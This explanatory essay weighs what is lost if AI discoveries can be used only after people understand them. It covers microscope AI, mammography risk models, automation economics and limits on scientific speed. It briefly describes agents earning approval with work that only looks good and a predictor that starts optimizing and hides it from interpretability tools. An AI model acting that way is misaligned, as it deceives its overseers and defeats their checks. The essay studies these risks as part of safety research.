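# The opportunity cost of routing AI-derived knowledge through human understanding

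## What it means to route AI knowledge through human understanding

AI systems now find patterns in medical images, design scientific instruments and prove mathematical conjectures, often in ways that nobody can fully follow. One proposal for using such systems safely is that people should study what a model has discovered, understand it, and only then act on it themselves. The main objection is that this limits the benefit of AI to what people can understand in the time they have.

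Clairity Breast is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. It uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years. The Radiological Society of North America reported in *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025) that researchers ran it on about 245,000 mammograms from women whose later health they could look up. Cancer incidence was 5.9% among the women the model rated high-risk and 1.3% among those it rated average. Incidence differed much less by breast density, which radiologists already report. It was 3.2% among women with dense breasts and 2.7% among the rest. Constance Lehman, the senior author, called the prediction "a job that radiologists just can't perform." Her claim calls for some caution because she is also chief executive of Clairity, the company behind the model,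 but DenseBreast-info, an information site on breast density, also describes the patterns that such models use as too subtle for people reading mammograms.

A 38-year-old woman with no family history of breast cancer might have an AI risk score of 2.4% even though her radiologist sees nothing unusual in the images. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026) reports that the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US advisory body on cancer care, recommend that women aged 35 or older with a score above 1.7% consider an MRI scan in addition to their yearly mammogram. Her doctor can therefore offer her an MRI because of something that neither of them can see. The scan may not benefit her, since a score could predict cancer well while the extra scans achieved little. Targeted Oncology (2026) lists a trial, MIRAI-MRI, that is still measuring the benefit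 of scans triggered by an AI score.

Researchers have part of an explanation. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined Mirai, another model that predicts risk from mammograms. The researchers cut the images into small squares, grouped the squares that Mirai represents in similar ways, and worked out which groups go with a higher risk of cancer. Some groups showed dense tissue or tiny calcium deposits, which a radiologist would recognize as meaningful. Others consisted mostly of skin markers or of the clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy, which reflect the woman's medical history rather than the biology of her tissue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) found only 14 studies that tried to explain mammography models, and none had tested whether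 the explanations help radiologists in their work.

### The requirement and its opportunity cost

The understanding requirement is the rule that nobody may use an AI's discovery until a person understands it well enough to act on it. "Understands" has to mean knowing why the result holds. If knowing that the score predicts cancer were enough, the doctor in the example would already understand it, and the rule would forbid almost nothing.

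The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. Here it is V − U, where V is the value AI would yield without the requirement that its knowledge pass through human understanding, and U is the value it yields with that requirement. The retained share, U/V, is the fraction of AI's potential value that is kept.

An invented example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose that breast density helps doctors in one region catch 10 cancers early each year. Researchers then extract a few features from an AI model, understand them and teach them to radiologists, and the number rises to 14. The model's full score, which nobody can explain, would have raised it to 30. The requirement has done no harm if the baseline is the past, since the region catches 4 more cancers early each year than it used to. But the full score would have added 20, so the opportunity cost is 16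 early detections a year and the retained share is one fifth. A world that followed the requirement could likewise make faster scientific progress than ever before and still forgo most of the gains AI could have provided.

Waiting for an explanation also means losing the benefits of use in the meantime, even if the explanation eventually arrives. Zittrain (2022) notes in *Intellectual Debt* that chemists discovered aspirin in the late 19th century, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late 20th. A strict understanding requirement would have kept it from patients for most of a century.

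V − U is only the value we give up by routing AI knowledge through human understanding. We give it up in exchange for safety, and the reasons for wanting to do so come from a particular picture of how advanced AI might work.

### Microscope AI

The best-known form of the proposal is microscope AI, in which developers train a model that only predicts, and then look inside it, instead of building agents, which are AI systems that take actions in the world. The idea goes back to Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Nick Cammarata coined the name. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, warning that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.) In that account, Olah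 objected that people who worried about AI had nonetheless accepted that somebody must build agents.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a recipe, which comes to four steps:

1. Train a predictor. Developers pick a body of data that they want to understand and train a model to predict it.
2. Check that the model is not pursuing goals of its own. Researchers examine it for optimization, which here means an internal search for whatever would best achieve some aim, and they halt if they find any.
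3. Inspect what the model has learned about the data.
4. Let people decide. The new knowledge informs human decisions, and the model itself takes none.

The second and third steps depend on interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its internals. This is hard because nobody designed those internals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explains that developers set the conditions under which a network grows, then find billions of numbers with no obvious meaning inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for the parts of a network that play a definite causal role in its computation.

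Results so far vary with the material. *Glyph* (2026) describes a tool that extracts concepts from models of clinical data. Its developers counted a concept as interpretable if a description of it could be used to tell cases apart with at least 75% accuracy. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports and associated with a higher risk of disease, 88.6% passed. The developers had expected a high figure because the reports already describe the findings in words. Methods for images have done less well. Pesapane and colleagues cite a test of heatmaps, which are meant to mark the part of a mammogram that drives a model's output. Depending on the method, the heatmaps scored between 0.30 and 0.41 for locating the lesion, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

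Olah often explained the microscope using the example of Google Translate. Someone who pastes in a French letter gets an English letter back and learns no French. But to translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about both languages: which words can stand for which, how word order shifts, and what a phrase implies in different settings. A microscope would give people direct access to that knowledge. Unlike an ordinary tool, which is valuable for its output, it would be valuable for what people see when they look inside the network. The risk score is like the translated letter, in that people can use it without learning what the network knows. The study of Mirai's image groups gives a first, partial and unclear view of that knowledge.

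A reader who knows no French grammar can use the English letter immediately, but the knowledge inside the network is useful only to someone who studies it. The opportunity cost comes from the time that study takes. Olah imagined that researchers might one day translate an entire network into code that people can read, and acknowledged that the code could be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. A person could follow any given page, but reading all of it would take years, and a new model might arrive before anyone had finished. Olah also thought it unlikely, though not hopeless, that microscopes could compete with agents.

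Microscope AI and the understanding requirement are separate ideas, though people often discuss them together. Hubinger's 2019 post describes using the model's insights to inform action "with a human in the loop or in some automated way." In the automated version, software could extract a regularity from the predictor and pass it to a scheduling program or a laboratory robot without anyone needing to understand it. Hubinger's 2020 overview is narrower and covers only guiding human decisions. The strict understanding requirement is thus one reading of the proposal, and the one that gives up the most. It also applies more broadly than microscope AI in one respect, because it restricts how people use a discovery, not how they build the system that made it. A laboratory could have AI agents work on a problem and still refuse to use the answer until its staff understood it.

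### Why anyone would accept a cost

An agent chooses actions for their expected consequences, including their effects on people. If developers train an agent by rewarding it whenever its human supervisors approve of its work, it can earn the reward by working well or by producing work that only looks good to them. A more capable agent has more ways to produce work that only looks good, and its supervisors will find this harder to notice.

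A system that only models the world is trained to make its predictions match what happens, so it does not choose its outputs for their effects on people. When Clairity Breast returns a score of 2.4%, the score may be wrong, and it may depend on a biopsy clip, but it was not chosen to influence the radiologist. Microscope AI adds a second layer of protection because people study the model's internals instead of following its advice, so a person chooses what happens next for reasons that person can state.

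This argument depends heavily on the second step of the recipe, which Hubinger doubts is straightforward. A good enough model of the world will be able to answer questions such as which action would be best for a certain agent in a certain situation, and it is hard to see how it could do so without searching internally for good actions. For example, a program that predicts a chess champion's moves has to find strong moves. Modeling and optimizing may therefore not be cleanly separable, even in theory. In practice, a model might also begin to optimize, and hide that it was doing so, before tools were good enough to detect it.

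### Three rules for using what an AI has found

The doctor with the score of 2.4% could follow any of three rules.

Under the understanding requirement, the doctor does not act on the score itself but can order a scan because of breast density or a difference between the left and right breast, which researchers have used to build a simpler and more readable approximation of Mirai. The doctor cannot use anything else the network has detected until somebody can say what it is and why it is associated with cancer.

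The checking rule is weaker because it allows people to use a result once a reliable test confirms it, even if nobody understands why it holds. For the risk score, the test compares its predictions with what happened to a large number of women. Medicine has worked this way for a long time. The leaflet Zittrain quotes for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Physicists can accept this too. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow interviewed in *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026), ranks reproducibility above interpretability.

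Mathematics has the most exacting test, the proof checker. This is software, such as Lean, that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, so it can certify a proof that no mathematician has understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that the new proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, depend on software checks, and that one proof's author does not yet fully understand it. Under the checking rule, other mathematicians may build on both results today, but under the understanding requirement they would have to wait until the author, and then they themselves, understood the proofs.

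People who accept answers that work without finding out why accumulate what Zittrain's 2019 essay calls "intellectual debt." A test also supports only the specific claim being tested. The comparison with later cancers supports the claim that the score predicts cancer, but a separate trial is needed to test whether a high score should lead to an MRI scan.

US law on medical software makes roughly the same distinction as the one between understanding and checking. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs a 2016 law exempts from regulation as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Programs that do not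 qualify can still be used in patient care, but the agency regulates them as devices.

The last rule is to let the system act. The software would read the mammogram, book the MRI scan and set the date of the next appointment without a person reviewing any of these decisions. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes something close to this in research. Anthropic set about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and they found a previously unknown enzyme system mostly on their own. The company's experts do not yet know what the enzymes do. People would still decide whether to use the enzymes in a laboratory or a patient, and they could follow any of the three rules in making that decision.

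## The argument that the requirement gives up most of AI's value

Anyone who thinks that the retained share, U/V, would be small has to explain where the rest of the value would go. The fullest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Most of the value that advanced AI could yield comes from work it would do, and nobody can get that value by studying a model.
2. People could never grasp much of what AI discovers, however long they studied it.
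3. People would take so long to learn the rest that they would lose much of its value.
4. The requirement leaves people no other way to recover these losses.

If all four premises hold, the requirement gives up most of AI's value. The premises about grasp and speed apply only to value that comes as knowledge. But the losses compound, so even three moderate ones would leave little of that value.

### Work that people would still have to do

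Hubinger rated each proposal in the 2020 overview partly on performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. For microscope AI, this was perhaps the biggest open question. Hubinger named two kinds of job it would probably not cover. One is fine motor control. A model trained on recordings of surgery might contain a detailed account of how hard to pull a stitch in different tissues, and surgeons who studied it might sew better, but they would still have to sew every stitch. The other is making low-level decisions that are too numerous to hire a person for each. Software could reprice a shop's million products every hour, but no shop would pay staff to do that, however well they understood demand.

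Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that work of this general kind, not research, will account for most of AI's value. Their essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, was published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and does not discuss microscope AI. They were responding to people such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expect AI to benefit the world mainly through research. If Amodei and Hassabis were right, microscope AI might keep much of the value, since it supplies scientific knowledge.

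Barnett and Erdil start from past growth in US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, which rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to private R&D, and Barnett and Erdil add about the same for public R&D, based on a 2023 paper by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of labor productivity growth. Spending is similarly weighted toward capital, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion for private R&D.

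They then compare what more labor and more research would each add to output. The labor elasticity of output is the percentage by which output rises when labor rises by 1%. It is about 0.6 in the United States, so AI that did the work of 10% more workers would raise output by about 6%. They estimate that the elasticity for R&D is about a fifth as large. Erdil has a commercial interest in the conclusion, having since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labor. The blog post *You Better Mechanize* discusses its launch.

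The 20% figure probably understates how much growth depends on knowledge. Better management and the spread of good methods between firms also raise total factor productivity, and people could learn about both from a model. Counting all growth in total factor productivity as knowledge would raise the share to 0.8 points out of 1.9, or about 42%. Capital deepening also depends on knowledge, since firms can buy a new kind of machine only after somebody has invented it. Epoch AI also considers the objection that R&D benefits many firms besides the one that pays for it, so low spending need not mean low value. In response, it cites a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, who assume that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. Even their estimates imply an elasticity of only about 0.3, half the figure for labor.

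Critics have raised the more basic problem that growth figures miss much of a cure's value. GDP counts what people pay. A cheap pill that cured a common cancer would add little to GDP, and might even reduce it by ending expensive treatments, but patients would value it far above its price. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also warn that GDP may not fully capture the gains in welfare from AI. Hubinger was more optimistic about science than Epoch AI. The 2020 overview includes a proposal to train AI only on scientific and technical problems, and suggests that solving problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. If cures and similar discoveries are worth that much, the premise about work is weaker, and the argument depends more on whether and how soon people can understand the discoveries.

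Another criticism is that the historical figures describe research done by people, who can hold only a few things in mind at once, manage several hours of hard thought a day and take decades to train. Research without those limits might contribute far more than a fifth of growth. This may well be right, but it does little to help defenders of the understanding requirement, which would keep those limits in place. The loss would come from people's slowness instead of from work left undone.

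Research also involves much work that knowledge cannot replace. Epoch AI examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, listed in the O*NET occupational survey, and judged that only six required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The other eight included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. These judgments were guesses, but if they are roughly right, a laboratory that received a perfect explanation of a disease from a microscope AI would still need people or robots to do most of the remaining work. Barnett and Erdil conclude that AI will automate much ordinary work before it fully takes over research. Critics reply that AI research could be an exception, since its salaries are high and it tolerates trial and error.

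More recent economic work also treats automation as a source of very large gains. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute paper, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an AI that takes over a growing share of cognitive work. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas explain how automation could have such a large effect: if capital can replace labor, a shortage of workers no longer holds back output. They think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4–5% more reasonable. That would also be a large gain, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing at 2%,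 about the current rate, becomes only a third larger.

Users seem to want finished work as well. Anthropic, which tracks use of its Claude models, reports that people increasingly delegate whole tasks to them and collaborate with them less.

All of this counts more against microscope AI, which has no agents, than against the understanding requirement, which restricts only the use of discoveries. An agent that processes insurance claims by following the insurer's written rules is not using a discovery, so someone who accepted the requirement could still allow it, and much of Epoch AI's "broad automation" might be allowed too. A robot hand is a harder case, because it learned its grip in training and nobody may be able to explain that skill. If such skills count as discoveries, the requirement also forbids the robot, and the premise about work applies to the requirement almost as fully as to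 microscope AI.

### Knowledge that people cannot grasp

People might be unable to understand a discovery because it is too large or because it is too foreign. Size may be the easier problem. Olah compared a fully translated network to the Linux kernel. Many people maintain that code and each understands a part, so no single engineer needs to know all of it. A team could understand a large discovery in the same way, though this would take staff and time. Dividing up a discovery works less well when its parts matter only in combination. A doctor might understand each of a thousand weak signs of cancer and still not understand why together they give one woman twice the risk of another.

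*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* addresses foreignness through a curve that Olah liked to draw, a conjecture about how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. For example, a linear regression that predicts house prices gives the amount that each extra room adds to the price. The curve then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only partly match the real ones. One unit in such a network might respond to some dogs and some rugs.

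The curve then rises again as models become capable enough to form cleaner concepts. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the less capable AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to about human-level performance and then reverse. Beyond that point, the model's concepts would still be crisp but would seem alien, because they would rest on distinctions that people do not make.

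That last fall matters most for the opportunity cost. The discoveries people most want from AI are the ones they have been unable to make themselves, and many of these would probably depend on concepts from beyond the peak, where people would understand AI least.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides some evidence on the rising part of the curve. It used more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online to measure how interpretable 767 units were in nine image models, including GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Making models larger did not by itself make them easier to interpret. This counts against the simplest version of the curve. It does not refute Olah, because his claim was about better models and not just larger ones, and because a single unit may be the wrong place to look for a concept.

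Evidence for the last decline is much weaker. Classifiers of ordinary photographs reveal little about concepts that no person has. Some of the patterns that Mirai used in mammograms turned out to be skin markers and biopsy clips, so a feature that nobody recognizes at first may have an ordinary explanation. But researchers can report only the patterns they identify, so their successes are a poor guide to how much they can't identify.

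In the same post, Hubinger suggested that the final drop in Olah's curve might occur only because Olah assumed an unaided human overseer. For an amplified overseer, meaning a person who can consult AI models while working, models might keep getting easier to interpret, or at least level off at a high degree of interpretability. For example, the person could ask one model to explain a strange concept using familiar ones, and another to find cases where the explanation fails.

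Hubinger was thinking of overseers who want to know whether a model is safe, and understanding a discovery well enough to use it takes more than that. If the assistant's explanation lets a person see why the result holds, they have met the requirement, and the premise about what people can grasp becomes much weaker. But if they can follow the explanation only by taking the assistant's word for its hardest steps, they are again relying on an AI's output, which the requirement was supposed to prevent. How often each would happen depends partly on how well people can learn unfamiliar concepts, which experiments can measure.

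### The time that understanding takes

Waiting for people to understand what an AI has learned would lose some of the AI's value, even if they could eventually understand everything. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and Olah mostly agreed with it. A tool AI, in the sense Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011, works like Google Maps. It calculates and displays a good route, and a person decides whether to drive it. An agent would also drive the route. Microscope AI also places a person between the AI and the action.

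Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a project takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for a person who reviews its work. An AI ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 hours. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 1.09 hours, almost all of which is the person's hour. Replacing the person would have saved a tenth of the time at the start and would now save more than nine tenths. Gwern applies the same reasoning to high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, a better algorithm can at most double the speed, and that limit would ruin a firm whose competitors trade without people.

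The person may also make the results worse. Gwern describes the history of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later the program proposed moves and people chose among them, which still helped a great deal. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing games because of their own errors, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People ended up mostly preparing opening moves. Overseers also lose skills they rarely use, just as drivers do when they always follow a navigation system, so they become less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

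Gwern's examples mostly involve a person approving each action, but people only have to understand a discovery once. A trading firm might learn from a model that two prices tend to move together, work out why, and write an ordinary program that trades on the pattern thousands of times a second. The shop in the earlier example could do the same with its prices. This weakens Gwern's point and also Hubinger's about low-level decisions, because people's slowness then limits how fast they can take in new discoveries but not how often they can use old ones. The approach fails when nobody can turn the discovery into rules that people understand. Clairity's risk score is an example so far, because radiologists can't see the patterns the network uses and so can't write them into a program.

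Scientists already report delays of the kind Amdahl's law predicts. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output. Speeding up one stage of research had moved the bottleneck to the next. But the scientists were waiting for tests, which the checking rule would also require, so the survey does not show that understanding is the slow step.

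Gwern thought a second argument was more important, that agents also learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1 and can check whether a given point is above or below it. If the points arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the cutoff to within ε, or about 1,000 for an error of 0.001. A learner that picks its own points can halve the remaining interval each time by testing its middle, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) points, or about 10 for the same error.

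The Go program AlphaGo is a larger example. Its developers first trained it to predict human moves, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the human games it had trained on.

If Gwern is right, people who look inside a pure predictor will find less knowledge than an agent would have acquired. Hubinger was less worried about this, since the success of GPT-2, an early language model trained to predict text, suggested that powerful predictors would be competitive to train. Hubinger was unsure how much effort it would take to extract what they had learned. The loss Gwern describes is again specific to microscope AI, since the understanding requirement does not stop a laboratory from training agents.

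Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas. But the economic pressure to adopt them would remain, including from competitors who do not wait for people to understand.

### Ways to reduce the loss

Hubinger listed three considerations in microscope AI's favor, which bear on different premises. The first is that some uses of advanced AI involve only a few important decisions. A company that chooses a new factory site once in ten years can take a month to study what a model has learned about the options. This counts against the premise about speed, since a month's delay matters little when the decision is rare and the stakes are high. It also counts against the premise about work if decisions like these turn out to be the main use of AI.

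That last condition seems doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on labor in explicit R&D, and most of that money pays for routine work. Hubinger gave the work of chief executives and AI research as examples of high-level decisions. A chief executive may make a few large decisions a year, but AI researchers also make many small choices about code and experiments, and waiting for a person to understand each one would slow them considerably.

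Customers and business partners may also pay more for a human decision-maker, perhaps because people find it easier to negotiate with one another. An agent's work in these jobs would then be worth less than its skill suggests. This would weaken the premise about work by reducing V, without increasing U, the value that people get with the requirement. Moll and Imas likewise count what they call relational goods among the reasons growth may disappoint enthusiasts. If people continue to want a human teacher or nurse, part of the value expected from automation would be unavailable even without the requirement.

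Hubinger's remaining point is that people could use what they learn from microscopes to build other systems safely, and those systems could do the work that microscopes cannot. This is an objection to the fourth premise, and it has the most potential to change the conclusion. Olah had an idea of how this might work, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls deliberate design. Developers currently try many techniques and keep whatever scores best. Olah compared this to building bridges by piling up wood, and hoped that interpretability would let developers work more like engineers who have analyzed the structure and know why it works and where it is likely to fail. If developers understood a surgical robot this well, it could sew the stitches and still satisfy the requirement, and the opportunity cost would mainly be the years people needed to reach that understanding.

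Whether this is realistic depends on how well deliberately designed systems perform. Olah considered it an open question whether they could match systems designed by automated search. Gwern expects that they could not, because networks whose settings and architecture come from automated search will outperform those designed by hand. If he is right, the robot that people understand would be worse at surgery than the one they do not, and part of the loss would be permanent. Deliberate design also does not avoid the premise about grasp, because engineers cannot build with a concept that none of them understands.

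## The reply that science already moves at a human and physical pace

The case for a large loss depends on AI's discoveries paying off much sooner if nobody had to understand them first. Many scientists doubt this. Researchers already wait for mice to breed, patients to enroll, committees to meet and colleagues to read their work, and an AI that had the right idea in an hour would have to wait as well. If the doubters are right, V is smaller than enthusiasts expect, and people could come to understand much of what the AI found during the wait. Most of the writers who hold this view were responding to forecasts of very fast progress. They do not discuss microscope AI, so applying their arguments to the understanding requirement takes a further inference.

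Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) describes delays in research from a biologist's point of view. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from submission. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding a mouse colony with the right genotype takes many months, and some disease models give useful results only after the animals have aged. Ethics boards and university lawyers take months more, and peer reviewers may ask for revisions that take years. AI mostly speeds up reading, generating hypotheses and analyzing data. If reading and generating hypotheses make up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%, as Amdahl's law implies.

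The same arithmetic helps defenders of the requirement. Suppose a project takes five years and the scientists need three months to understand the AI's idea behind it. If they can study the idea while the mice are breeding, the requirement adds no time. If they must understand the idea before running the experiment, the project takes 5% longer. Which case applies depends on whether an experiment counts as using a discovery. A rule that exempted experiments would cause less delay, but it would also let an AI steer what laboratories do for reasons that nobody there could follow.

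### Limits on what intelligence can speed up

One of the clearest lists of these limits comes from an optimist. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, five factors could hold back a very intelligent AI:

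- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and smarter physicists would be short of the same results.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measurement grow until they ruin a prediction. Even a very powerful AI could generally predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
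- Constraints from people. Laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works. Amodei's examples include nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei nonetheless guesses that AI could speed up the major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

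These are guesses by the head of an AI company, but he gives reasons for them. He says roughly one discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. They spent some of that time running experiments to learn how it works, so a missing idea explains only part of the delay.

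CRISPR is an awkward example for both sides. It suggests that a lack of human insight held biology back for years, which counts against the view that experiments alone set the pace. But using CRISPR to edit genes is fairly easy to explain, even though it was hard to think of. If an AI had proposed it in 1990, biologists might have understood it within weeks, so requiring human understanding first would have caused little delay. The requirement causes long delays when a discovery is hard to understand as well as hard to find.

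### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor look for the limit in scientists themselves. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress seems to have held steady or slowed.

Scientific progress has no agreed measure, so people who argue that it has slowed draw on five lines of evidence. Park and colleagues counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, and found that such papers make up a shrinking share of the total. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in papers' titles, as a sign of new ideas, and found that the number stopped growing in the early 2000s. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from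 the 1910s to the 1980s. They rated the older discoveries about as highly as the newer ones, although science had far more people and money by the end of the period. Matt Clancy found that 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 had appeared within the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Bloom and colleagues found that it takes ever more researchers to keep up the pace of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

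All five have weaknesses. Scientists may simply have changed how they cite, and the measure of disruptiveness misses AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein structures that won its developers a Nobel Prize. The growing age of Nobel-winning work could mean slower recognition instead of slower science. Narayanan and Kapoor think it very clear that science achieves less per researcher and per dollar, but are less sure what has happened to overall progress.

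Narayanan and Kapoor put much of the blame for slow scientific progress on a shortage of attention. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. When the number of papers grows, readers fall back on famous ones, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to find readers. Universities make this worse by rewarding what they can count. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI that helps people produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam. Such AI could also create more errors for other people to find. They had already collected machine-learning mistakes that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

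They also argue that science advances through human understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe predicted the planets' motion accurately by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. More accurate predictions would not have led them to put the Sun at the center. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues recently trained a network on 10 million planetary orbits, and it became excellent at predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity. A field that settled for predictions like these might keep a wrong theory for longer and lose the ability to train scientists or think of new problems.

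If that is right, V is lower than it looks, because using discoveries that nobody understands would slow later research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this matters less in areas such as weather forecasting, where people mainly want the result, than in pure mathematics, where many regard understanding as the goal. But the argument supports paying people to explain discoveries, not waiting for the explanations before using them. Meteorologists can issue an unexplained forecast today and study it next year. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that few people would bother, because researchers advance their careers by solving problems, not by explaining existing solutions. Universities and funders could reward explanation without delaying the forecasts.

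### What AI has changed so far

Two large studies have compared the output of scientists who use AI with that of others. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, the researchers had a language model rewrite older abstracts, noted which words it tended to use, and looked for the same pattern in newer abstracts. After scientists first showed signs of using a language model, they posted more papers than similar scientists who showed none. The difference was 36.2% in an archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 52.9% in one for biology and 59.8% in one for social science.

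Quality did not clearly keep up. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but with a worse chance for papers written with it. Reviewers have therefore lost a quick way to guess which papers deserve their time, just as more papers are arriving. But AI users drew on a wider range of earlier work. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer papers. The study cannot establish that AI caused any of this, and its data predate models that reason at length before answering.

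*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognize AI use from titles and abstracts flagged about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not.

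To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper. By this measure, AI research covered 4.63% less ground than other research. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often, so they looked less like the beginnings of a new field. AI research clustered where data were plentiful. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully show cause and effect.

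Other evidence on breadth is mixed. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analyzed more than 227 million works and also found that AI-supported research was concentrated in a few topics and, in many fields, retracted more often than other research. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure combining novelty with citations. The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to work on, and only highly capable AI draws scientists toward novel research.

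None of these studies shows which step was holding progress back. Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) comes closer because it examines what happened when one step suddenly became easy. In July 2021, AlphaFold2's predictions gave biologists access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures. Basic research on proteins that had lacked a structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. But Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had turned to the newly covered proteins. This fits the view that other steps set the pace of drug development, though the effect may just need more time.

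Biologists can read a structure that AlphaFold predicts, but they cannot fully explain why the network predicts that structure and not another. A strict requirement for human understanding might therefore have kept them from using the predictions, and they would have lost some of the extra basic research, even though it had not yet led to new drugs.

### Discoveries that institutions can use

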